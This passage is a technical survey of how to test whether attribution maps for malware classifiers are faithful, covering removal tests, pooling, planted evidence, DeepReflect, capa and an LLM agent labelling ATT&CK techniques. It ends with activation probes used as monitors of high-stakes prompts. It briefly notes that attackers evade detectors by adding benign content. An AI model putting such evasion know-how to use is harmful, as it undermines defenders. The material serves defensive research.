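The first step can already separate attribution methods. Warnecke and colleagues removed features in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of falling scores, where a smaller area means a more accurate explanation. For their Android detector with long inputs, the area was 0.50 for integrated gradients, 0.86 for the plain gradient, 0.92 for LIME and 0.97 for Kernel SHAP, so removing the instructions that Kernel SHAP ranked highest had almost no effect. The ranking of methods differs between detectors. On a detector of security flaws in source code, LIME and integrated gradients both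 had an area of 0.57. The test can also favour a method whose reference input matches whatever replaces the removed features.

Removing a region shows whether it was needed for the flag, and keeping only that region shows whether it was enough to trigger the flag. Suppose a classifier scores a file 0.9 when the file contains certain evidence and 0.1 when it doesn't, and the evidence can be in regions A and B.

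| What the classifier responds to | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Keep only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A or B (duplicate evidence) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A and B together (interaction) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With duplicate evidence, a correct highlight on A fails the removal test but passes the keep-only test. With an interaction, it passes the removal test and fails the other. Comparing the joint fall in the score with the two separate falls distinguishes the cases:

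$$I_{AB} = O_{AB} - O_A - O_B$$

Here $O$ is the drop in score after removing the regions in the subscript. $I_{AB}$ is 0 in the first row, +0.8 for duplicates and −0.8 for the interaction. Eight regions form only 28 pairs, but 4,000 windows form almost eight million, so an analyst can test only some of those. Under max pooling, the map leaves a duplicate blank, so testing pairs of highlighted regions would miss it, and the analyst has to remove the top region and draw a new map.

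The keep-only test needs a comparison with a file that contains only fill. If that file scores 20 percent, as the file of zeros did with MalConv, a kept region that scores 25 percent has added only 5 points.

Varying the rest of the input makes the test less dependent on any one fill. The Anchor method, one of the five that Fan and colleagues compared, searches for a rule about a few features that preserves the verdict in at least a chosen share of randomly altered copies. Lu and Thing (2022), in *PhilaeX*, instead start from an empty input, add features until the classifier's score is as close as possible to 50 percent, and then look for further features that push the score towards the original verdict. This suits a reviewer who wants to know what brought a file up to the threshold.

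### Falls in the score without lost evidence

A program with zeros in place of its header is unlike anything in the training data, and its score may change for that reason alone. *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?* (Mitu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, shows how large such an effect can be. Its networks sort programs into 14 classes from greyscale images with one pixel per byte. Networks trained on images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels were right over 99 percent of the time. Mitu then tested a network trained at 224 by 224 pixels on images that had been shrunk to 48 by 48 and enlarged again. Its accuracy fell to about 40 percent with one resizing method and almost to chance with two others. The images still held enough information to identify the class, but in a form that this network had never seen.

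Removing random regions of equal size helps to detect whether the score fell because the altered files are unfamiliar to the classifier. If this lowers the score almost as much as removing the highlighted regions, the alteration itself is probably responsible. Training a new classifier on the altered files would remove the unfamiliarity, but it would only show whether the remaining bytes can predict the label, and the original classifier may have used other bytes.

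The fill that replaces the highlighted bytes can also affect the classifier's score. Zeros resemble the slack between sections, and random bytes resemble packed code. Bytes from a benign program look natural but may push the verdict towards benign. If two fills give very different results, at least one is affecting the score through its own content.

### Zeroing named sections in malware images

de Jonge (2026), in *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, another TU Delft bachelor's thesis, ran most of these steps. Its 10,010 programs came from 14 equal classes, including benign Windows programs and benign programs in ELF, the Linux counterpart of the PE format. As in Rietveldt's thesis, the malware samples no longer contained their harmful code. De Jonge converted the programs to images of 224 by 224 pixels and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image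 network with 18 layers, which reached 99.93 percent accuracy.

The thesis made a map of each file with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP in turn, and scored each section by averaging the map over the rows of pixels the section occupies. It then averaged these scores over all files in a class, or family, and zeroed that family's top-ranked sections in every test file.

Zeroing the top-ranked section cut accuracy to 62.9 percent using SHAP's ranking and 77.0 percent using Grad-CAM's. Zeroing the top two cut it to 38.6 percent using Grad-CAM's ranking, and zeroing the top three cut it below 50 percent with all three methods. Guessing would be right 7 percent of the time. LIME's ranking had the smallest effect at every step. Filling the sections with random noise instead of zeros gave similar results.

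In the reverse test, zeroing the two lowest-ranked sections left accuracy above 99.8 percent with every method. Zeroing the three sections that Grad-CAM ranked lowest reduced accuracy to 64.3 percent, about 8 points below the result for three random sections. Grad-CAM was worse than chance at finding three unimportant sections, although it had found important ones. Zeroing the four sections that LIME ranked lowest caused a similar drop. SHAP's ranking did best, with 85.7 percent accuracy after zeroing five sections.

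The sections zeroed for comparison were chosen at random, so they could be larger or smaller than the top-ranked ones. De Jonge therefore measured the correlation between a section's size and its score, and found it was weak (0.10 for Grad-CAM, 0.01 for LIME and 0.13 for SHAP). But a weak correlation over all sections doesn't show that the few zeroed ones were of ordinary size. SHAP gave the code section more weight than the other methods did, and Rietveldt notes that code is generally the largest part of such files. SHAP's lead when one section was zeroed may therefore come partly from zeroing more of the image.

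Ranking sections by family is a bigger limitation for a reviewer. The test removed the same sections from every ransomware sample, whatever that sample's own map had marked. The results support the average map of a family, but a reviewer needs to know whether the map of one flagged file is right.

The resizing also blurs small sections together. In the ELF files, the .init_array and .fini_array sections have identical average scores under all three methods, probably because they usually share a row of pixels.

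De Jonge takes the agreement between the methods, whose rank correlations averaged 0.91 to 0.95, as further support. However, all three methods had the same bottom nine ELF sections, which raises the correlation, and Grad-CAM and SHAP shared only three of their top ten. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Averaging over whole sections and families may hide much of the disagreement about single files.

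The run times differ far more than the rankings. Grad-CAM took 35 seconds for the whole test set, SHAP 27 minutes 23 seconds and LIME 31 minutes 15 seconds. SHAP tested 100 masked versions of each image and LIME 500, while Grad-CAM needed a single backward pass. For a queue of thousands of files, an analyst could run Grad-CAM first and spend the saved time on removal tests.

All three methods ranked .rdata, .data and .eh_frame highest among the sections of the Windows files. The compiler generates .eh_frame to handle errors while the program runs, so the network may be recognising compilers instead of malware families. A removal test can confirm that a classifier relies on such a shortcut.

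### Packed code and a noise fill

Rietveldt trained the same kind of network on programs from eleven packers and drew maps with ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. ScoreCAM weights each filter by how the network's confidence changes when the filter's map masks the image. To test removal, Rietveldt replaced each section with random noise and compared the effect with that of replacing a random region of the same size. The table gives the F1 scores after removal. Before removal, they were at least 0.99 in every row.

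| Files | Code removed | Random region, size of code | Data removed | Random region, size of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Code encrypted | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Code compressed | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

ScoreCAM highlighted compressed code almost as strongly as ordinary code, yet removing the compressed code left F1 at 0.999. Rietveldt concludes that the network did not depend on the compressed code, and that a strong highlight does not prove the network used the highlighted region.

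The noise fill leaves room for another explanation. Compressed code already looks like random noise, so replacing it with noise changes little that an image network could detect. If the network relied on the noisy texture, that texture was still there after the replacement. Rietveldt mentions a similar bias in networks trained on compressed files, where noise in the code section is normal. Repeating the test with zeros in place of the code would show whether the texture mattered.

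The equal-size comparison also has a weakness, because a random region as large as the code covers much of the rest of the file, including data the network needs. In unpacked files, removing such a region reduced performance more than removing the code did. But removing the code still lowered F1 from 1.00 to 0.67, so the network depended on the code to some degree. The comparison is more informative for small regions, so an analyst can split a large section into pieces before testing it.

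The encrypted files are a useful check on this test because the experimenter knows where the information should be. If every file uses the same key, identical code produces identical encrypted bytes, which a network can learn. Using a new key for each file largely destroys that pattern. Removing the code lowered F1 to 0.95 and 0.88 in the two fixed-key variants, but only to 0.98 in both random-key variants. As expected, the test found more dependence on the code when the key was fixed.

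The two theses' results don't fully agree. Rietveldt removed .rdata, .data and related sections from unpacked files and still got an F1 of 0.96. De Jonge found .rdata and .data among the most important sections in Windows files, and removing the top three sections from those files left less than half the predictions correct. Both used a ResNet-18 and a collection of the same size and classes, but Rietveldt also flipped images at random during training and used dropout. De Jonge chose which sections to remove by family and might have removed code from some families. Running both removal procedures on one trained network would show whether the results differ because of the networks or only because of the tests.

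### Separating the classifier from its pooling

A map can pass every removal test even if its ranking results from the pooling rule. Suppose a file has 400 windows and the classifier has a single filter. The header's one window has the value 3.0, and the code's 40 windows each have the value 1.0. The other windows and the fill have the value 0.

| Pooling | Credit to header | Credit to code | Fall without header | Fall without code |
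|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Mean | 7% | 93% | 7% | 93% |

Both maps are faithful, even though they rank the regions in opposite orders and the filter responds to the same bytes in each case. To measure this effect in a real classifier, a researcher can freeze the trained filters, which keeps the local values the same, then replace the pooling rule and retrain only the output layers. The researcher also has to retrain the output layers of a control copy with the original pooling rule, because retraining alone could move some highlights, and check that accuracy holds up, because filters trained with max pooling may work poorly with the mean. This test takes far less computing than training whole networks with different pooling rules, but it can't measure how pooling affects what the filters learn.

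Randomising the learned weights tests whether the map depends on training. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018 and, according to Fan and colleagues, found that some widely used methods for images produce maps that don't depend on either the network's parameters or its training data. Such a map may look convincing because it follows the outlines of the input, but it can't explain what the network learned.

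With MalConv, the result depends on which weights are randomised. The filters alone determine where each peak lies, so randomising only the output layers changes the strength and sign of each window's credit but not which windows can be highlighted. A gradient map that still highlights the same locations after this isn't defective.

Randomising the filters should move the peaks. A 200,000-byte file has 400 windows. If each window were equally likely to contain a peak, a header that fits in one window would get about 0.3 of the 128 peaks, but in MalConv's maps for "malicious" the header gets about 71. If random filters also put dozens of peaks in the header, training could not be the reason they cluster there, and the cause might be the header's unusual mix of bytes. Max pooling would keep the map sparse in either case.

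### Planting evidence in advance

With a planted-evidence test, a researcher doesn't have to guess what the classifier learned. The researcher could take benign programs, append a block of equal length to each, and write a fixed 300-byte pattern into half of the blocks. They would then label the files with the pattern "malicious" and train a new classifier on these labels. If the two halves are otherwise alike, only the pattern predicts the label, so a faithful attribution map has to mark it.

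The researcher can then move the pattern into the resources and see whether the highlight moves with it. For MalConv, the pattern should move by a whole number of windows. Planting two copies tests how the map handles duplicates, and making the label require two different patterns tests how it handles interactions. A map that finds planted patterns may still fail on real malware, where the evidence may be weaker and more scattered.

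*Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tests the classifiers themselves by planting evidence in bags of artificial instances, each a list of 16 random numbers. Every positive bag contains at least one positive instance. During training, every negative bag also contains an easily recognised "poison" instance, unrelated to the positive instances. At test time, the poison instances appear in the positive bags instead.

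The move doesn't affect a model that learned to find positive instances, but it reverses the answers of a model that learned to call a bag positive unless it contains poison. Raff and Holt measure this with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive bag above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives 0. In a second test with the same trick, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance.

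| Model | Training AUC, one kind | Test AUC, one kind | Test AUC, two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| MI-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.827 |
| MIL-Pooling (attention) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Tran-MIL | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.678 |

Four models scored perfectly in training, but their results were completely reversed in testing. The model mi-Net passed the first test because it scores each instance separately and takes the highest score, so a negative instance can't lower the result. The similarly named MI-Net combines information from all the instances before its final layer, which can learn to respond to something missing. Raff and Holt stress that passing doesn't prove a model follows the standard assumption about bags, since one older model passed the first test even though its design doesn't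 follow it.

Like MI-Net, MalConv may score a file as malicious because the file lacks something that benign files contain. Its output layers receive 128 maxima and can give any of them a negative weight. An attribution map can't highlight missing content unless its absence leaves a mark in the bytes, as a zero in the certificate field does. Removal tests miss it too. Copying a region typical of benign programs into the flagged file would reveal the effect if it lowered the score. Attackers do the same when they add harmless content to evade detection, and Raff and Holt note that this has worked on commercial anti-virus software.

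### What the impossibility results leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attributions can be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in the score. For a model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, linearity means that each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

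A complete method can give an input the same attribution in two models that respond differently to changes in it. Suppose each model has one input, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 between these values. The second model's score rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1. A complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both cases, but increasing the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's score and lowers the second's.

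With many inputs, the same freedom exists for each feature. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Suppose a user reads the attribution and decides which of two behaviours the model has. Let the specificity be the worst-case probability of being right when the first behaviour is true, and the sensitivity the same for the second. Then

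$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin flip also achieves. The proof assumes continuous inputs, but according to the paper it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

Attribution methods might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the score and at detecting whether the score depended on that feature. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images.

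The theorem concerns changes that stop short of the reference, while a removal test replaces a whole region with fill. It therefore doesn't rule out using integrated gradients to predict the result of a removal test that uses their reference as fill. But they can fail at this too. In the earlier example of a maximum, they gave most of the credit to a window whose removal changed nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. Removal tests do this to determine whether a region mattered.

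Comparing attribution methods is a poor substitute for such tests. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so two methods that satisfy the same axioms may agree even if neither shows whether the classifier used the highlighted region.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated. Two training runs can then produce equally good models that rely on different features. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs unless it leaves some features tied. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of ranking reversals below 1 percent and reports interchangeable features as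 ties.

Files contain many correlated features, because one compiler or packer can leave marks in several sections, so retrained classifiers may rely on different ones. An average over 25 models describes what classifiers trained on this data tend to use, but only one of them raised the flag. A reviewer who wants to know why needs that classifier's map, even if retraining would change it. Maps from retrained copies can then show which of its highlights depend on the random start of training.

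## Testing whether the highlighted region is the malicious part

A map can pass every removal test and still mark only harmless bytes, because removal tests measure only how the marked bytes affect the classifier's output. To check whether those bytes are malicious, an analyst needs ground truth, which for malware is usually a list of the functions that carry out the attack.

### Faithful maps of harmless bytes

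*SoK* (2022), which examines explanation methods in security, includes a PDF malware classifier with 99.6 percent accuracy. SHAP listed "author_dot", a feature describing the document's author field, among the relevant features. A malware expert had never considered it a sign of malware. An author's name doesn't harm a computer, but a faithful explanation has to include the feature if the classifier used it.

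*Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (Baral, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about CFGExplainer, a tool that highlights parts of a program's control flow. Its developers evaluated it with a keep-only test, so if the classifier reacts to a harmless trace left by the compiler, CFGExplainer will highlight that trace and pass the test.

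When a map doesn't match the ground truth, either the map is unfaithful or the classifier used something harmless. Running the removal tests first helps tell these cases apart. The match rate should also be compared with chance, because if a fifth of a program's functions are malicious, random highlights will be right a fifth of the time.

### Matching source code to compiled functions

The source code of some malware has leaked, and it shows what each function is for. Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, collected 18 leaked projects, compiled each one, and stripped out the names. Two of the researchers independently labeled the source functions with techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They noted the code that supported each label and settled their disagreements by discussion,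 which produced 210 labels on 122 functions. They could then transfer each label to the matching compiled function.

Those 122 labeled functions make up about 0.6 percent of the 21,876 functions in the 18 compiled programs, because compilers add helper functions and library code. One keylogger, for example, has 25 functions in its source code and 1,361 after compiling.

Matching functions in the source code to the compiled program can fail. *DeepReflect* (Downing, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) labeled three malware programs from source and searched the compiled versions for the same functions, using distinctive strings and calls to Windows functions as markers. It couldn't locate 14 to 30 percent of the malicious functions, depending on the program. Some had obscured strings and calls, and the disassembler, which turns bytes back into instructions, had failed to recognize others as functions.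 The paper counted all of these as benign, so a tool that found one would be marked as producing a false positive. The functions hardest to recognize may also be underrepresented in the labels.

Even the boundaries of functions are uncertain. *Padding Matters* (2025) explains that different detection methods are likely to find different sets of functions in the same program. In one of Downing and colleagues' programs, a rule-based tool got credit for finding a malicious function because it detected a call that was in the neighbouring function.

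Function labels also cover only code. In the MalConv maps by Perasso and colleagues, about half of the squared scores in malicious files lay outside the code section, where we can't use these labels to check whether a highlight is right.

### Labels from analysts and rules

Without source code, analysts have to reverse-engineer the program. Downing and colleagues recruited five analysts with two to seven years of experience, who labeled 177 functions. Labeling each function took 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer, and the analysts didn't always agree. Many actions, such as ending a process, occur in both malicious and benign programs.

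Downing and colleagues also corrected some of their own labels. Their tool had marked a function that they had labeled benign, but when they looked more closely, they found that the function erased the history of remote desktop connections. They updated this label and others like it. If they rechecked only the functions the tool had marked, these corrections could only improve its results.

Often there are no detailed labels. *MalLoc* (2025) uses a language model to locate malicious code in Android apps. In one real malware app, it correctly marked 6 of 21 classes and 17 of 66 methods. Nobody had labeled the whole app, so there was no way to calculate how much it had missed.

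Rules can label many files without an analyst reading each one. Ballenthin and Raabe (2020) introduced *capa*, Mandiant's open-source tool for recognising what a program can do. Its standalone version contains more than 890 rules. For example, one rule labels code "create TCP socket" if the numbers 2, 1 and 6 and a call to one of two Windows functions all occur in the same basic block, a short run of instructions that ends in a jump. Other rules match combinations within a function or a whole file. The detailed output gives the location of every match.

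A capability can be harmless. Every web browser creates TCP sockets, and the rules that Google Threat Intelligence (2026) listed in May include one for reading the date from a web server's reply. Labels taken directly from capa would include a lot of harmless code and miss any attack that no rule covers. They are more useful as a first pass for an analyst to check.

### Code that an autoencoder can't rebuild

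DeepReflect, the tool by Downing and colleagues, learns what benign programs look like and marks code that doesn't fit, rather than explaining a detector's verdict.

1. A disassembler divides the program into basic blocks. DeepReflect describes each of the first 20,000 blocks by 18 numbers: two for its position in the control flow, six counts of instruction types, and ten counts of Windows calls by category, such as files or network.
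2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, processes these descriptions.
3. DeepReflect compares each original value $x_i$ with the rebuilt value $\hat{x}_i$ and marks the block if the error $(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$ reaches a threshold $\varphi$.
4. Every function with at least one marked block goes on the analyst's list.

DeepReflect's autoencoder was trained on about 18,600 benign programs and no malware, so it rebuilds common benign code well and unfamiliar code badly. This approach needs no function labels, but unfamiliar code isn't always malicious. If the training programs had no network functions, DeepReflect would mark every network function. It can also miss malicious code that resembles benign code. It missed a function that steals video game installation keys, possibly because some benign games read the same keys to check for a valid copy.

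Downing and colleagues tested DeepReflect on the three programs they had labeled from source code: rbot, a botnet program from 2004; pegasus, a banking trojan from 2016; and carbanak, banking malware from 2014. According to the abstract, DeepReflect detects 80 percent of malicious components, compared with 43 percent for capa, and reduces the number of functions to review by 85 percent. The 80 and 85 percent figures come from different thresholds.

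For the comparison with capa, Downing and colleagues used the labels to set each program's threshold so that 80 percent of its malicious functions would be detected. The 80 percent was therefore chosen in advance, and the result is the false positive rate of about 25 percent. An analyst with a new file has no labels to set the threshold this way. If the 25 percent applied to carbanak, the analyst would get about 45 malicious functions mixed with about 545 benign ones.

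Downing and colleagues measured the 85 percent reduction at a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of about 5 percent. The table is based on their counts for the three labeled programs at this threshold.

| Program | Functions | Malicious | Marked | Marked and malicious | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rbot | 440 | 92 | 62 | 39 | 63% | 42% |
| pegasus | 536 | 49 | 102 | 22 | 22% | 45% |
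| carbanak | 2,236 | 56 | 77 | 8 | 10% | 14% |

Downing and colleagues give the overall detection rate at this threshold as 40 percent, though these counts give 35 percent. Both figures are below capa's 43 percent. A fair comparison would set DeepReflect's threshold so that both tools had the same false positive rate. DeepReflect's precision is still two to four times what random picks would achieve. Its true precision may be higher. If the labels miss 14 percent of rbot's malicious functions, about 15 malicious functions are unlabeled, and some could be among the 23 false positives.

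DeepReflect found some functions that capa missed. One of them, in rbot, records keystrokes but doesn't look up the Windows functions it needs until it runs, so capa had no calls to match. *Dynamic capa* (Elhamer, Ballenthin and colleagues, 2024) has since extended capa to records of a program's behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. These records can reveal calls that are hidden in the file, so the 43 percent no longer describes everything capa can do.

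Across 25,206 malware samples, DeepReflect marked an average of about 24 of 664 functions per sample. These averages give a 96 percent reduction in functions to review, but averaging the reductions for each sample gives 85 percent, because samples with few functions tend to have smaller reductions. At 15 to 30 minutes each, 24 functions take 6 to 12 hours to review.

The time saved is probably less than the number of functions suggests, because a function needs only one marked block to get on the list, which favours long functions. Marked functions had 96 blocks on average, compared with 17 for all functions. These figures are uncertain, because the longest marked function reportedly has 134,734 blocks, while the longest function overall has only 22,947. Some harmless code also remains on the list. Of 119 marked functions that analysts labelled consistently, 60.5 percent were malicious and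 the rest benign.

### The comparison with SHAP

DeepReflect also did better than SHAP. In rbot, 63 percent of DeepReflect's 100 highest-ranked components were malicious, compared with 49 percent of SHAP's. The shares were 23 and 14 percent in pegasus, and 11 and 1 percent in carbanak.

SHAP and DeepReflect weren't compared like for like, because SHAP explained a separate classifier that sorted programs into malware families or benign software. That classifier couldn't learn from DeepReflect's 18 features, so Downing and colleagues gave it a simpler set, and it classified 83.9 percent of the test files correctly. SHAP's lower precision could be due to the classifier's errors, its features or SHAP itself. They also trained an autoencoder on the simpler features, and it did worse than DeepReflect, so part of DeepReflect's advantage comes from its features.

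Even a perfectly faithful explanation might have ranked low in this test. To tell two malware families apart, a classifier can use any difference between them, including harmless code that only one family contains. If it does, a faithful explanation should highlight that code. Downing and colleagues also set negative SHAP values to zero before adding them up by function, which removed evidence against the predicted class. The comparison shows that DeepReflect was more useful than this SHAP setup for finding malicious functions in three programs, but it doesn't show whether SHAP's explanations were faithful.

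### Behaviour subgraphs

Baral and colleagues build the search for malicious code into the classifier. They start from calls to sensitive Windows functions, such as those that change the registry, and trace the control flow backwards to find the basic blocks that lead to each call. Each chain of blocks is a behaviour subgraph. One network processes a program's behaviours in order, and another analyzes the structure of each one. Together, the two networks assigned programs to 43 malware families with 99.87 percent accuracy.

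The labels come from inspecting about 50 samples of each family by hand. Baral and colleagues turned the recurring patterns into rules that give every behaviour a threat score from 0 to 1, relative to the other behaviours in the same program. To test localisation, they measured what share of the behaviours labeled malicious appeared among the $K$ behaviours that contributed most to the classification:

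$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|B_{\text{malicious}} \cap B_{\text{top }K}|}{|B_{\text{malicious}}|}$$

Coverage was between 0.80 and 1.00 in ten programs, with an average of 0.92. However, the test is partly circular, because the network also uses the threat scores as weights when it pools the behaviours:

$$v = \sum_t \frac{S_t}{\sum_j S_j}\, h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's internal description of behaviour $t$, and $S_t$ is that behaviour's threat score. A behaviour with a score of zero has no weight in the pooled result unless all the scores are zero. The malicious labels used in the test come from the same scoring process, so the pooling rule favours the behaviours labelled malicious. Comparing the results with a ranking by threat score alone would show how much the network adds. Training the network without the scores would show whether it can still find the malicious behaviours.

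Coverage also doesn't penalise false positives, since a list of all behaviours would have a coverage of 1.00. The behavi
 scores are relative, so the most suspicious behaviour in a program generally gets a score of 1, even if the program is harmless. The 43 classes are all malware or adware families, so the results don't show what the method would highlight in a benign program that a detector had flagged by mistake.

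### An agent that assigns attack techniques

TTPDetect, a system by Xuan and colleagues, uses a language model to determine which functions carry out which ATT&CK techniques. It first gives the unnamed functions descriptive names and summaries, then searches for plausible pairs of functions and techniques. For each pair, the model reads related functions as needed and follows a checklist for that technique to decide whether the function carries it out.

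Xuan and colleagues tested 14 techniques on 181 functions. Average precision was 93.3 percent and average recall 93.8 percent, compared with 72.3 and 68.5 percent for a simple prompt. Precision fell to 77.8 percent without the checklists, and recall fell to 74.3 percent without access to related functions. In one case the model read a function that saves browser cookies to a file but didn't recognise it as preparation for theft, because nothing in that function sent the file anywhere and the evidence for a malicious purpose was in other functions.

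These results depend on the mix of functions in the test. Two thirds of the 181 functions had at least one technique label, but such functions are rare in compiled programs. A locator that wrongly marks 2 percent of harmless functions would make about one error among the 59 unlabeled functions in the test, but 100 in a program with 5,000 harmless functions.

The system also did well on eight real malware programs without source code, where manual checks confirmed 83 of its 95 findings, or 87 percent. But each finding is a technique attributed to a whole program, so the 87 percent doesn't measure how often the system picked the right function. Recall is harder to judge because only two of the programs had detailed expert reports. The system found six of the seven techniques those reports documented.

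The main tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o reached only 76.4 percent precision and 74.5 percent recall, so newer models might do better than any of these results. The model may have seen the leaked source code during training, which could have made the function test easier, so Xuan and colleagues included two malware families that first appeared after the models' training data ended.

An ATT&CK label doesn't always indicate harm either. "Process Discovery" applies to any code that lists running programs, whatever its purpose. High accuracy on this technique means the system recognises the action, but an analyst still has to decide whether it is part of an attack.

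### Explaining the detector or building a separate locator

To show analysts where to look, a security team can explain its existing detector's decisions or run a separate locator on the flagged files. Only an explanation of the detector can show why it flagged a file. If the detector flagged a file because of a zero checksum, a locator might correctly mark a keylogger in the code, but the team wouldn't learn that the detector had relied on the checksum. An explanation also requires no function labels and can cover the whole input, including the headers.

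A separate locator is better for finding out what the program does. The detector's pooling rule doesn't limit it, so it can mark both copies of a duplicated routine. The team can also keep it when the detector changes, and train it on data that wasn't used to train the detector, such as function labels or descriptions of attack techniques.

Locators that analyze code need readable code, though. Downing and colleagues' unpacking tool succeeded on 47,878 of 64,245 malware files, about three quarters. A byte classifier can still produce a map for the remaining files, but the map may mark only the packed block.

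False alarms are a harder problem for a locator, because it searches for malicious code in a file that may not contain any. If DeepReflect's false positive rate of 5 percent also applied to benign programs, it would mark about 33 functions in a benign program with 664. An analyst could spend a day or more reading them.

*AsmRAG* (2026) both detects malware and locates it within a program. It compares the program's functions with those of known malware and shows the analyst one "anchor function" that represents the match. The most similar function could be a harmless utility, such as one that handles text, because many programs contain the same utilities. *AsmRAG* therefore looks for a function that resembles a whole group of malicious functions. This keeps the explanation short, but a single function can't show an attack that is spread over several.

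A team that can use both should compare the results. If the detector's map and the locator mark the same function, the analyst can start there. If the map marks a shortcut but the locator finds malicious code, the flag was right but the detector still needs fixing. If the map marks a shortcut and the locator finds nothing, the flag may be a false alarm. The likelihood depends on how many malicious functions the locator would have had to miss. With a 40 percent chance of finding each one, it would miss a program's only malicious function 60 percent of the time. If the misses were independent, it would miss all ten malicious functions in a program only 0.6 percent of the time, but obfuscation can hide many functions at once.

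## Finding the trigger when the monitor is a probe on model activations

Like MalConv, a probe pools local scores into one verdict, but it computes those scores from the activations of a language model that has already processed the text, so the score at one token can depend on everything before it. This helps the probe recognise harm that is not evident from any single word, but it also means the highlighted token may not be the one that caused the flag.

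### From activations to a verdict

A simple probe works in four steps.

1. The language model processes the text. At one chosen layer, it represents each token $j$ by a long list of numbers, the activation $a_j$. In Llama-3.3-70B, the list has 8,192 numbers.
2. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights $\theta$ and adds up the products, which gives the token score $s_j = \theta^\top a_j$. Researchers call $\theta$ a direction, because the score measures how far the activation points that way.
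3. Pooling merges the scores of all $n$ tokens into one number, $z$.
4. A sigmoid function turns $z$ into a probability, and the monitor raises a flag if the probability is above a threshold.

Training usually fits the probe to one label per text and leaves the language model unchanged. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares six pooling rules. Each allows a heatmap that colours every token by its score, but how the colours relate to the verdict depends on the rule.

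| Pooling | Pooled score $z$ | Reading a heatmap of the token scores |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | Only the final token's colour affects the verdict |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | Each colour, divided by $n$, is that token's exact share |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | Only the darkest token counts |
| Softmax | $\sum_j s_j\, e^{s_j/\phi} \big/ \sum_k e^{s_k/\phi}$ | Dark tokens count for more than their colour suggests |
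| Attention | $\sum_j v_j\, e^{q_j} \big/ \sum_k e^{q_k}$ | Needs two maps, one of $v$ and one of $q$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$ | The darkest run of $T$ tokens counts |

The number $\phi$ controls how strongly softmax pooling favours high scores. An attention probe learns one direction that gives each token a value $v_j$, which measures how high-stakes it is, and another that gives it a number $q_j$, which determines its weight in the average.

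McKenzie and colleagues show maps of both the values and the weights for two prompts. In the first, "money" and "launder" have high values and high weights, and the probe classifies the prompt as high-stakes. In the second, "jammer" has a high value, but most of the weight goes to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classifies the prompt as low-stakes. A heatmap of the values alone would highlight "jammer", even though that word had little effect on the classification. Multiplying each token's value by its share of the weight gives its contribution.

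Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also use covariance pooling, which records how pairs of learned features vary together across the text:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (L^\top a_j)(R^\top a_j)^\top$$

Here $L$ and $R$ are learned matrices. The formula is still a sum over tokens, so we can calculate each token's contribution exactly, as with the mean.

### Six pooling rules on high-stakes conversations

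McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They generated the training data with GPT-4o. The first examples contained words that revealed the label, so the researchers had GPT-4o generate situations first and then messages about them in different tones, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by such words. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers tested them on six outside datasets.

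Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best. The top probes had an average AUC above 0.91. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. The probe used about a millionth as much computation as language-model monitors with similar accuracy.

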